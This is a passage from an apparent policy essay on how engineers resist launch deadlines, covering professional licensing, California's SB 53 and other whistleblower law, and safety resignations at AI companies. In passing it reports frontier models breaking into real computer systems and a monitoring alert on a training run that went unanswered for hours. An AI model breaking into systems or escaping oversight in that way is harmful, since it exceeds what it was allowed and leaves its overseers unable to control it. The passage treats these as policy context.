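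The hotline opened in August 1996 and got one or two inquiries a week, mostly by email. Volunteers discussed the problem with each engineer without telling them what to do. One engineer had found that a breathing machine for infants could expose them to dangerously high pressure. IEEE's committee recommended supporting him, and the leadership agreed.

Unger (1999), in *IEEE Cases 1999*, describes another case that closely fits the conflict between safety and deadlines. An engineer, given the pseudonym George Ames, worked on software that connected patient monitors in a hospital's intensive care unit. His group was far behind schedule and considered cutting tests to catch up. Ames argued strongly against it and had some effect, but clearly felt that he had damaged his prospects there. Unger doesn't report how many of the tests were kept. IEEE made no inquiry, but Unger thought, plausibly,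 that a discreet one at that stage could have helped everyone, including the employer, because managers find it harder to dismiss an engineer when a large organisation is watching.

In August 1997 IEEE's executive committee closed its ethics hotline, mainly because its lawyers and insurance committee feared lawsuits. Unger's rebuttal is fairly strong. The professional body for US accountants, which had about as many members as IEEE, was taking more than 7,000 ethics calls a year and had never faced a lawsuit over them. Insurers offered IEEE $1 million of cover for about $5,000 a year. A task force that the executive committee had appointed recommended reopening the hotline, but the committee refused.

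IEEE may have had a better reason than the fear of lawsuits. Its members include managers as well as the engineers who complain about them, and a hotline volunteer hears only one side. Elden (2015), in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*, points out that in all three major cases IEEE supported, the employer had already fired the engineer. Elden wanted IEEE to mediate earlier, but by his account its board adopted a rule in 2005 that the ethics committee "shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes". He argues that this rule contradicts IEEE's bylaws, which still allow it to support engineers whose ethics put their jobs at risk.

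The accountants' hotline was getting roughly a hundred times as many calls as IEEE's, partly because IEEE had barely advertised its service. Accountants can also lose their licence for wrongly signing off a company's accounts, so questions about the rules are more urgent for them than they usually are for engineers at technology companies.

### How a signature becomes a veto

US states license engineers much as they license accountants. A candidate normally has to earn an approved degree, pass a general engineering exam, gain about four years of experience and pass a second exam in a particular field. According to NCEES, the council that runs the exams, the licensed engineer can then seal plans, which means taking personal responsibility for their accuracy and completeness.

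When the law requires a licensed engineer's seal, the company can't go ahead without it. The engineer can stop the work by withholding the seal, and managers have to persuade the engineer to provide it. The engineer can also say that refusing is a duty. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), members may approve only documents that meet the applicable standards. If they are overruled and this endangers life or property, they must tell the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

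Refusing to sign does little to stop a decision if managers can get the signature from somebody else. On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation to fly, and a vice president in Utah signed it instead. Licensing makes it harder to find another signer, because the second engineer also has a licence to lose, but a manager can still keep asking until someone agrees.

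Most engineers at US companies never need a seal because of the industrial exemption. Boykin, writing for NSPE, describes exemptions in state law that let unlicensed people do engineering work for their employers. In Massachusetts, for example, the exemption covers work that employees do as part of their jobs and for the company's benefit. LeMessurier needed a licence to design a tower for a client, but an engineer who designs software for an aircraft manufacturer generally doesn't need one.

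The exemption has a reasonable defence. A manufacturer is responsible for its own products, can test them before selling them, and often has to satisfy a specialist regulator. A building's owner can't put up trial versions of a tower to test the design. NSPE wants states to require a licence for anyone in charge of engineering that could affect public safety. It represents licensed engineers, who would get more work if states agreed, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

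### The exam that few people took

Software engineers had a chance to become a licensed profession, but most ignored it. Texas began licensing them in 1998. The following year, ACM's council opposed licensing because it thought licensing was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. In 2000, ACM withdrew from joint work with the IEEE Computer Society on defining the field because it thought the work was leading towards licences.

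Supporters of licensing continued without ACM. NSPE, two parts of IEEE and the Texas licensing board developed a national exam in software engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The first candidates took it in 2013. After five sittings, only 81 people had taken it, and NCEES announced that the April 2019 exam would be the last.

The exam's low turnout is weak evidence about whether licensing would make software safer. Hardly any software engineers needed a licence, so most candidates were paying and studying for permission to do work they could already do. They also had to pass the general engineering exam first, and IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent software engineers don't have the background for it. The turnout does show that a voluntary licence for AI engineers would probably attract very few of them, and those who most need to learn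 caution might be the least likely to apply.

In Canada the argument has been largely about who can use the title "engineer". Provinces license software engineers and have traditionally reserved the title for people with a licence. Alberta's regulator tried to stop a software company, Jobber, from calling unlicensed staff software engineers. It lost in court in 2023, and the province changed its law to let technology workers use the title. Restricting the title can help customers identify who is qualified, but it gives an employee no power over a launch, because the company can call the same person a developer instead.

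### Would a seal have prevented the gas explosions?

On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered the low-pressure pipes that served homes in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurized Gas Distribution System Caused Explosions, Fires* (2019).

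Columbia Gas was replacing old iron pipes with plastic ones. Devices called regulators controlled the flow of gas, using sensing lines that measured the pressure in the old pipe. Crews took that pipe out of use, but nobody had moved the sensing lines to the new one. As the pressure in the old pipe fell, the regulators let more gas into the pipes still in use.

The company's field engineer had no licence, and neither state law nor the company required one for this work. ISHN reported that the NTSB believed a thorough review by every department, along with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the missing step.

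The NTSB's conclusion is some of the best evidence for requiring a signature, but it covers the review and the seal together, and the review may have mattered more. A licensed engineer who looked only at the drawings, and didn't know where the sensing lines were, could have sealed the same mistake. But someone taking personal responsibility for the plans has a good reason to ask what is missing from them, and the review might never have happened unless a signer insisted on it.

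Licensing was only one of the safety issues the NTSB listed in the Columbia Gas case, along with risk assessment, project management and record-keeping. The NTSB blamed weak engineering management, and Columbia Gas's parent company had known since 2015 that excess pressure could cause a catastrophe, according to ENR's *Mass. Gas Leak Follows NTSB Final Report, Call for Reforms*.

The explosions are also a poor test of whether a seal helps an engineer resist a deadline, because nobody had spotted the missing step and been overruled. A required signature might have added a second reviewer at Columbia Gas, but the evaluator with five days has already seen the problem and needs a way to stop the launch.

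A Massachusetts law of 31 December 2018, less than four months after the Merrimack Valley explosions, requires a professional engineer's stamp on gas plans that could pose a material risk to public safety. The Massachusetts Legislature (2018) let companies keep the plans on their own premises but allowed the regulator to audit them. The detailed rules took until September 2021. The NTSB urged 31 other states to require a seal, and CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* quotes the complaint that every state requires a licence to cut hair.

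Comparing gas accidents in states with and without the requirement might take decades to reveal a real improvement, because disasters on this scale are so rare.

### What would a licence do for an AI evaluator?

Suppose the law required a licensed evaluator to sign the test report before a company could launch a model. The evaluator in the earlier example could refuse to sign until someone ran the missing tests. A colleague who took over would face the same choice, so the usual excuse that somebody else will sign anyway would be less convincing. Even a manager who disagreed would understand why an employee wouldn't risk a career for one launch.

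The threat to the licence has to be realistic, though. Suppose refusing to sign carries a 10% chance of a $1.65 million loss, as going over the manager's head did in the earlier calculation, and losing a licence would cost the engineer $3 million in future earnings.

| What the engineer does | What could go wrong | Expected cost to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sign | 10% chance of dismissal | $165,000 |
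| Signs, and the licensing board acts only after an accident | 1% chance of an accident, then a 50% chance of losing the licence | $15,000 |
| Signs, and the board audits one report in five | 20% chance of an audit, then a 50% chance of losing the licence | $300,000 |

If the board acts only after an accident, a selfish engineer will sign, because accidents are rare and the pressure from the manager is immediate. The same engineer will refuse if the board also does audits. These figures are invented, but the point holds for any severe, unlikely danger, which is the kind AI evaluators worry about most. The right to audit may therefore be the part of the Massachusetts law most worth copying.

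A licence wouldn't protect an evaluator from the kind of pressure that Boeing's certification staff felt, but an evaluator who was dismissed would keep the licence and could use it at another company.

The most serious objection is that a board can't punish an evaluator for breaking a standard that doesn't exist. Engineers who design steel frames can look up how much load a beam must carry, but nobody has an equivalent table for how many biologists should spend how many days trying to misuse a model. *Software Design Testing* (1999), from the Online Ethics Center, adapts for teaching a similar case that NSPE's ethics board considered in the 1990s. An engineer believes that his company's software is safe under existing standards, but knows that stricter ones are coming and that more tests would be expensive. The board concluded that how much testing is enough depends on the facts of each case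 and the engineer's reasonable judgment. That is sensible advice, but it would give an evaluator little protection against a manager who judged that less testing was enough.

Standards also take time to write. Massachusetts needed almost three years to finish its rules for gas pipes, a technology more than a century old. An exam on testing AI models could be outdated before the first candidates received their results. A licensing board could avoid some of this problem by examining candidates on methods that change slowly, such as how to design a fair test and report what it missed.

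Large AI companies might also shape the licence to suit themselves. They employ many of the people who would write the exam, and they could define competent testing as whatever they already do. A small company or a university group might then have to hire expensive licence holders to do work that its own staff understood better. But the large companies already write most of their own safety rules, and even a licence they had influenced would add an outside body that could discipline licence holders.

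A more practical difficulty is that hundreds of people may contribute to a model, and none of them can check all the work. Civil engineering partly solves this by letting licensed engineers seal work they supervised. But the head of a testing team doesn't supervise the researchers who trained the model, so a team head who signed that the model is safe would be vouching for work they never controlled. If each specialist signed only for biology or hacking, nobody would be responsible for a danger that combined the two.

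In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes a broad licence that engineers would need to build commercial AI products. The profession would develop technical standards for different fields and police its own members. A compulsory licence would solve the problem of the 81 candidates, but someone would have to decide which of the many people who work on an AI product count as its engineers. The scheme would also rely on the profession to punish its own members, which ACM and IEEE have seldom done.

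A narrower licence would avoid some of these problems. The law could require a signature only on the test report for the most capable models, and the signer would certify which tests the company had finished, not that the model was safe. The evaluator with five days could honestly certify the automated test and would have to mark the others as missing or incomplete. The executives could still launch unless the law also required the missing tests before release, but the company would have a record of the gaps on file that a regulator could audit. Registration would be lighter still, with no exam. A company would give the regulator the name of the person responsible for each report, and the regulator could remove from the register anyone who signed a false one.

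Nuclear power offers another approach, suited to dangers that arise before a launch. In the United States, reactor operators hold individual federal licences and have the authority to shut a reactor down if they think it is unsafe. An AI company could have a licensed person on duty whenever a highly capable model is training or running tests with access to tools. That person would only need to judge whether the training or test was under control, not whether the finished model would be safe for the public. Even this narrower job would need agreed rules on when to stop, written before the first licence holder could start work.

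## Does legal protection help engineers who speak up?

Until May 2024, engineers who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbade them to criticise the company. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the clause had no end date and covered even criticism based on public facts. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate committee that people who signed also had to "not tell anybody that you'd signed this agreement", the San Francisco Public Press reported.

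Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's contract, even though refusing put nearly $2 million in shares at risk. When the contracts became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the clause. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

OpenAI's promise left other AI companies free to propose the same terms. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose.

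### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked AI companies to support open criticism and not to punish staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

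The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argues that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers its signers feared broke no law. An engineer who thinks a model needed two more weeks of testing usually can't name a law the company has broken, because no law sets how long testing must take.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The signatories could reply that confidentiality agreements were what they were complaining about. But readers still could not judge whether the dangers were serious.

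Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap in the law with a hypothetical launch. A company's own tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. In mid-2025, when Bullock and Arnold were writing, it was highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal. An employee fired for reporting it confidentially to the government might have had no legal remedy.

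### What California protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, closes part of that gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of late January 2026, and only OpenAI was above the revenue threshold. Other companies may have since qualified by training newer models.

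All employees can now report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 requires large companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An engineer who reported a breach of the framework in 2024 was reporting a broken promise, but the same breach now violates state law. The misrepresented test results in Bullock and Arnold's example would probably violate it too.

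A smaller group of "covered employees" can also report dangers that break no law. The statute, as published by FindLaw, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator of biological risks almost certainly qualifies. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety probably do too, but a court may have to decide whether a product engineer who builds filters qualifies.

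The danger must be a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or it escapes control. A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of vulnerable users one at a time wouldn't count either, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

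Covered employees can take such a report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't explicitly protect employees who tell the public, even in an emergency, though that protection was one of the main demands of the Right to Warn letter.

Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses at least once a quarter with their directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses. The monthly update improves on OpenAI's own policy, which sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern.

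An engineer needs only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report to have a retaliation claim under SB 53. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, be identified by a manager, and have no protection under SB 53. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

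### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors and board members as well as employees. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed who was protected and which dangers they could report. The San Francisco Public Press found the amended bill weaker on every measure than federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

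The most serious gap in legal protection is the omission of contractors, because AI companies often hire them to attack models and test safeguards. LawAI thinks a court might treat a long-term, full-time contractor as an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that. Outside organisations that evaluate models aren't protected either.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower law. He said that protecting too many people would make it more likely that some would use the protection unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. That would be a strong argument against protecting leaks to the press, but it is weaker against protecting a contractor who writes to the attorney general, because the attorney general isn't a competitor and already receives reports from employees.

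The statute lets covered employees report a catastrophic danger before any harm occurs, and they can report violations of SB 53 without showing any harm. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the law's limits when it wrote that, except in the case of a predicted catastrophe, protection begins only after someone has been hurt. Most of the harm the newspaper had in mind appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who counts as a covered employee.

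Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, complained that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict whether the damage would be great enough to qualify for protection under California's SB 53. She overstates the problem, because the law asks for reasonable cause, not proof, but an engineer would still have to explain why an accident might hurt more than 50 people rather than 20. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* objects that employees carry too much of the responsibility for identifying these risks. Companies have to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't make them report a specific and substantial danger that hasn't yet caused an incident.

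### An evaluator told to skip a test

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example works in California for a large frontier developer. On Monday her manager tells her to skip the test on a version of the model trained not to refuse, because the launch is on Friday.

If the company's framework requires that test before launch, she is probably protected whether she objects to her manager, uses the internal channel or writes to the attorney general. The framework and the manager's instruction together give her reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law.

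If the framework calls for such tests only "as appropriate", skipping one may not be a violation, and she would have to report a catastrophic danger instead. She suspects the model would have crossed the company's warning line if it hadn't refused some questions. But crossing that line would be a reason to investigate further, not evidence that the model could help someone kill 50 people. The tests that might show this were cut because of the schedule. She might still have reasonable cause, which LawAI considers a fairly generous standard, but she couldn't be confident of it when deciding whether to risk her job.

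| Change to the example | Would California law protect her report? |
|---|---|
| The framework requires the test | Probably |
| The framework leaves the test to the company's judgement | Only if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger |
| The company publishes a report implying that it ran the test | Probably, but she can't report the false statement until the company makes it |
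| She is a contractor | Probably not |
| She tells a journalist | SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect this |

A vaguer framework gives a company's engineers less protection. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined were already vague, and company lawyers now have another reason to keep them that way.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

The evaluator would be better protected in New York. When the state passed its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, it left whistleblower protection to existing state law. That law protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers contractors, and significant harm to one person can be enough. She would still need a reason to think this particular model was dangerous, but she wouldn't have to estimate the number of victims.

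Illinois has also followed California's approach to regulating frontier AI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). But copying California's safety rules doesn't automatically protect someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and described New York as the exception.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. As under California's general law, an engineer needs a breach to report. But LawAI points out that the directive also protects family members, which SB 53 does not. That would be useful around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI and one person's report could endanger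 both careers.

No federal law in the United States clearly protects an AI engineer who warns of a danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect engineers who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model. Companies couldn't use a contract to remove these rights, so a clause like OpenAI's could no longer stop someone from going to the government. Like SB 53, the bill doesn't protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups.

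In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example of why the protections matter. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government. SB 53 would have helped only if the employee could reasonably expect catastrophic damage or could show that OpenAI was violating SB 53.

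### Dismissals with two explanations

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her opposing the planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove retaliation, SB 53 would probably not help her much. An adult mode is unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so to be protected she would need to have reported a breach of some other law.

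The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, is about how they handled information. The dismissals became public on 1 October. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI called them a response to a "breach of trust" and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI didn't say publicly what the researchers had done.

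Each researcher describes a different reason. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, none of the three was the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Korbak points to his contact with METR, which he says was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. Forlini reports that, by Wang's account, the company had given her access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

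OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 Democratic members of Congress asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

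Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Once the messages are gone, an employee who shared nothing improper might be unable to prove it, and a company with good reason for suspicion might be unable to show what the employee sent.

The members of Congress called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but SB 53 may not cover what they did. It doesn't list METR or Redwood Research as recipients of protected reports, so even a sincere warning to either might not be protected. Concerns that the three raised inside OpenAI could be protected if they involved a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Korbak, however, describes being dismissed for doing his assigned work with an outside investigator.

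### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employer rarely writes down that it is dismissing someone for raising a concern, and it can usually find another reason. Safety researchers handle sensitive material every day and often talk to outsiders, so a company that searches hard enough may well find that one of them has broken a rule. But AI companies do have secrets to protect, and an employee who has raised a concern can still leak a document.

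Suppose a company dismisses 5% of its staff every year for breaking rules, and 40 of its employees raise serious safety concerns. Two of the 40 would probably lose their jobs even if nobody resented their concerns. If four lose their jobs, it is reasonable to suspect that about two of the dismissals were retaliation, but the numbers don't show which two. If all four claimed retaliation, each would have roughly an even chance of being right, and a court normally requires more than that.

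SB 53 makes retaliation easier for an employee to prove. According to FindLaw, the employee must first show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Suppose an engineer reports a skipped test in March, and in April the company dismisses her for keeping confidential files on a personal laptop. If the company has dismissed everyone else it caught doing this, it will probably win. If it only warned two colleagues for the same thing, it will struggle to explain why it treated her differently. She may need the company's personnel records to find out about those colleagues, so the rule helps her most after she has started a lawsuit.

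An employee who wins the case can recover legal fees. A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees. Temporary relief suits a fast-moving industry better than a verdict several years later. But Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* argues that the law lacks a proper time limit for bringing claims and a proper set of remedies. The law also doesn't specifically address companies that take back shares, which could cost an engineer far more than lost salary.

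### Does protecting the engineer delay the launch?

None of these disputes includes a report under SB 53 or a similar law that changed a launch. Kokotajlo's refusal helped change OpenAI's contracts, but the change seems to have come mostly from publicity. But a successful report might leave no public trace. If the evaluator's complaint reached a company lawyer who told her manager to run the missing test, the company would have no reason to announce it.

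SB 53's whistleblower rules are mainly meant to protect the person who reports, and they could do this perfectly without delaying any launch. If the evaluator complains through the internal channel on Monday about a launch planned for Friday, her first update may arrive weeks after the launch, and the directors may not hear of her complaint for three months. If the company fires her for complaining, a judge could order it to give her job back, but the rules don't provide for stopping the launch.

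The officials who receive a report may lack the power to stop the danger it describes. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established that it is responsible for these risks. Whistleblowers are more useful to an agency with power over the companies they report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, can investigate and penalise the companies that whistleblowers name, and it has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

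California's fines are small compared with the cost of a delay. In the earlier illustration, each day of delay cost the company $4.5 million in sales. At that rate, the maximum fine of $1 million for violating SB 53's safety rules equals the sales lost in a little over five hours, and the $10,000 fine for retaliation equals about three minutes' worth. Executives may worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity, but the fines alone give them little reason to postpone a deadline.

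Legal protection can still affect launches by making people more willing to object. In the same illustration, the engineer faced an expected loss of $165,000 for a chance of delay worth $50,000 to them, so the law would have to prevent or repay about 70% of that loss for objecting to be worthwhile. The objection would still have only a 5% chance of success, because the protection wouldn't make the manager more likely to agree.

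SB 53 may have more influence before anyone files a report. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found that legal arguments worked best, and an evaluator can now tell her manager that skipping a test in the company's framework would break state law. The company can still remove the test from its framework, but it must publish a justification for any material change.

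## Do resignations and collective action change decisions?

An engineer who has no law to cite and can't stop a launch can still quit. Quitting usually comes too late to affect the launch that prompted it, but it might change later decisions if the company misses the engineer's skills or if the news alarms customers and lawmakers.

A company can answer an engineer's objection to one launch by waiting two weeks or adding a safeguard, but no single company can fully answer an objection to the race between AI companies. Most of the well-known resignations at AI companies are closer to the second kind. Two in early 2026 were narrower. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew. Caitlin Kalinowski left over its deal with the Pentagon, which she thought had needed more deliberation. Sam Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy",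 Gizmodo reported. Neither resignation is known to have reversed the decision behind it.

### Leike and the "shiny products"

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. He left in May 2024, two days after the company released GPT-4o. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had lost out to products for years. He had tried to change this from inside, and wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders for some time (Fortune, 2025). He called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done" (*Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*, Fast Company Middle East).

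Leike complained more about resources than launch dates. His team had struggled to get enough computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never received the 20% share OpenAI had promised. Delaying a launch by two weeks does little for a safety team that lacks the computing power to run its experiments.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team that same month, and more of its safety leaders left over the following year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left by late August. But on 28 May, less than two weeks after Leike's statement, OpenAI's board announced its Safety and Security Committee, which can now delay a release. His criticism may have hastened this, but the board was also dealing with the scandal over non-disparagement clauses that month, so it had other reasons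 to look more careful.

### Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's research on safeguards until February 2026, and planned to study poetry after leaving. His two-page resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril", and the crises he worried about went beyond AI. He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

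Sharma's letter got plenty of press coverage but led to no visible change at Anthropic. The company would have struggled to respond even if it had wanted to, because he named no launch, test or rule it could change. He may have had good reasons to be vague, such as protecting confidential work or sparing his colleagues.

### Coxon and the race

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought OpenAI staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it well but believed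 they had to get there first.

Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that deadlines had already overridden safety work at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he had been there for only four months. He predicted that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought fear of OpenAI and China sometimes amounted to paranoia, which people used to justify pressing on.

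An Anthropic researcher's resignation post reached more than 100 million people overnight (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Dozens of members of Congress then called for action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same legislation.

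House Republican leaders, who controlled the timetable, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, although the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." President Trump had largely dismissed such worries as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), but three weeks after the post he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies. The summer's break-ins and a letter from more than a thousand AI staff had come before the post, so it is unclear how much Coxon influenced the accord.

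Coxon's resignation had no visible effect on any company's schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some evaluations because their models had broken into real computer systems. On the day he posted, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what people should do about the danger. Gizmodo pointed out that he had revealed no secrets, which Coxon himself acknowledged. Both criticisms are fair, but a warning can be useful without being new. In September, many people who had never read a safety framework learned that some of the people building AI thought it might kill them.

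### Robinson and trial and error

Of the four, David Robinson came closest to describing deadline conflicts. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that he had quit because OpenAI was not taking the care he thought necessary "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026).

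He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long Chinese account of the essay, reports his argument that a company working by trial and error is bound to have failures from time to time, and that the failures grow as the systems become more powerful.

Suppose that one launch in ten leads to a serious failure, and that each new model can do twice as much damage as the last. To keep the expected damage from rising, the company would have to halve the chance of failure with each launch. After ten launches, that chance would need to be down to about one in 10,000. The company couldn't confirm such a low rate from its own launches, because it will never have anywhere near that many. It would need other evidence that the model was safe, and getting that evidence before a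 launch takes time.

The doubling is invented, and the real figure could be much lower. According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better, so the chance of failure may fall as models improve. The same executives accept that the consequences can be worse when a powerful model fails. The disagreement is therefore about whether the chance of failure falls faster than the possible damage grows, and nobody has good measurements of either.

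An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had recently done both. It paused some of its training in August. A few days before Robinson's essay, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety, the model did not meet the company's standards (94.5 WPTI, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*, 2026).

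But both decisions came after OpenAI's models had broken into other people's systems, which is how Robinson says trial and error works. He also described a failure that happened after the company had strengthened its defences. A monitoring system raised an alert about a model in training, but the run continued until staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later. That is longer than the 30 minutes in OpenAI's rule for top-priority alerts, though the rule may not have applied to this run.

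Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow methods from aviation and nuclear power. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. A company could hire such people next month. He also wanted researchers to find a way to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. That could take years, so his second request amounts to an objection to the race to build them.

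Robinson helped write OpenAI's rules, so he had as good a chance as almost anyone to change the company from inside. But he found that people who were constantly rushing seldom had time to consider major changes, and he concluded that pressure to change would have to come from outside. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he blamed the company's culture more than its rules. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, took the resignation itself as evidence, because someone so pragmatic had decided the problem was too deep-rooted to solve from within.

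| Who left | Main objection | What followed | Could the resignation have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
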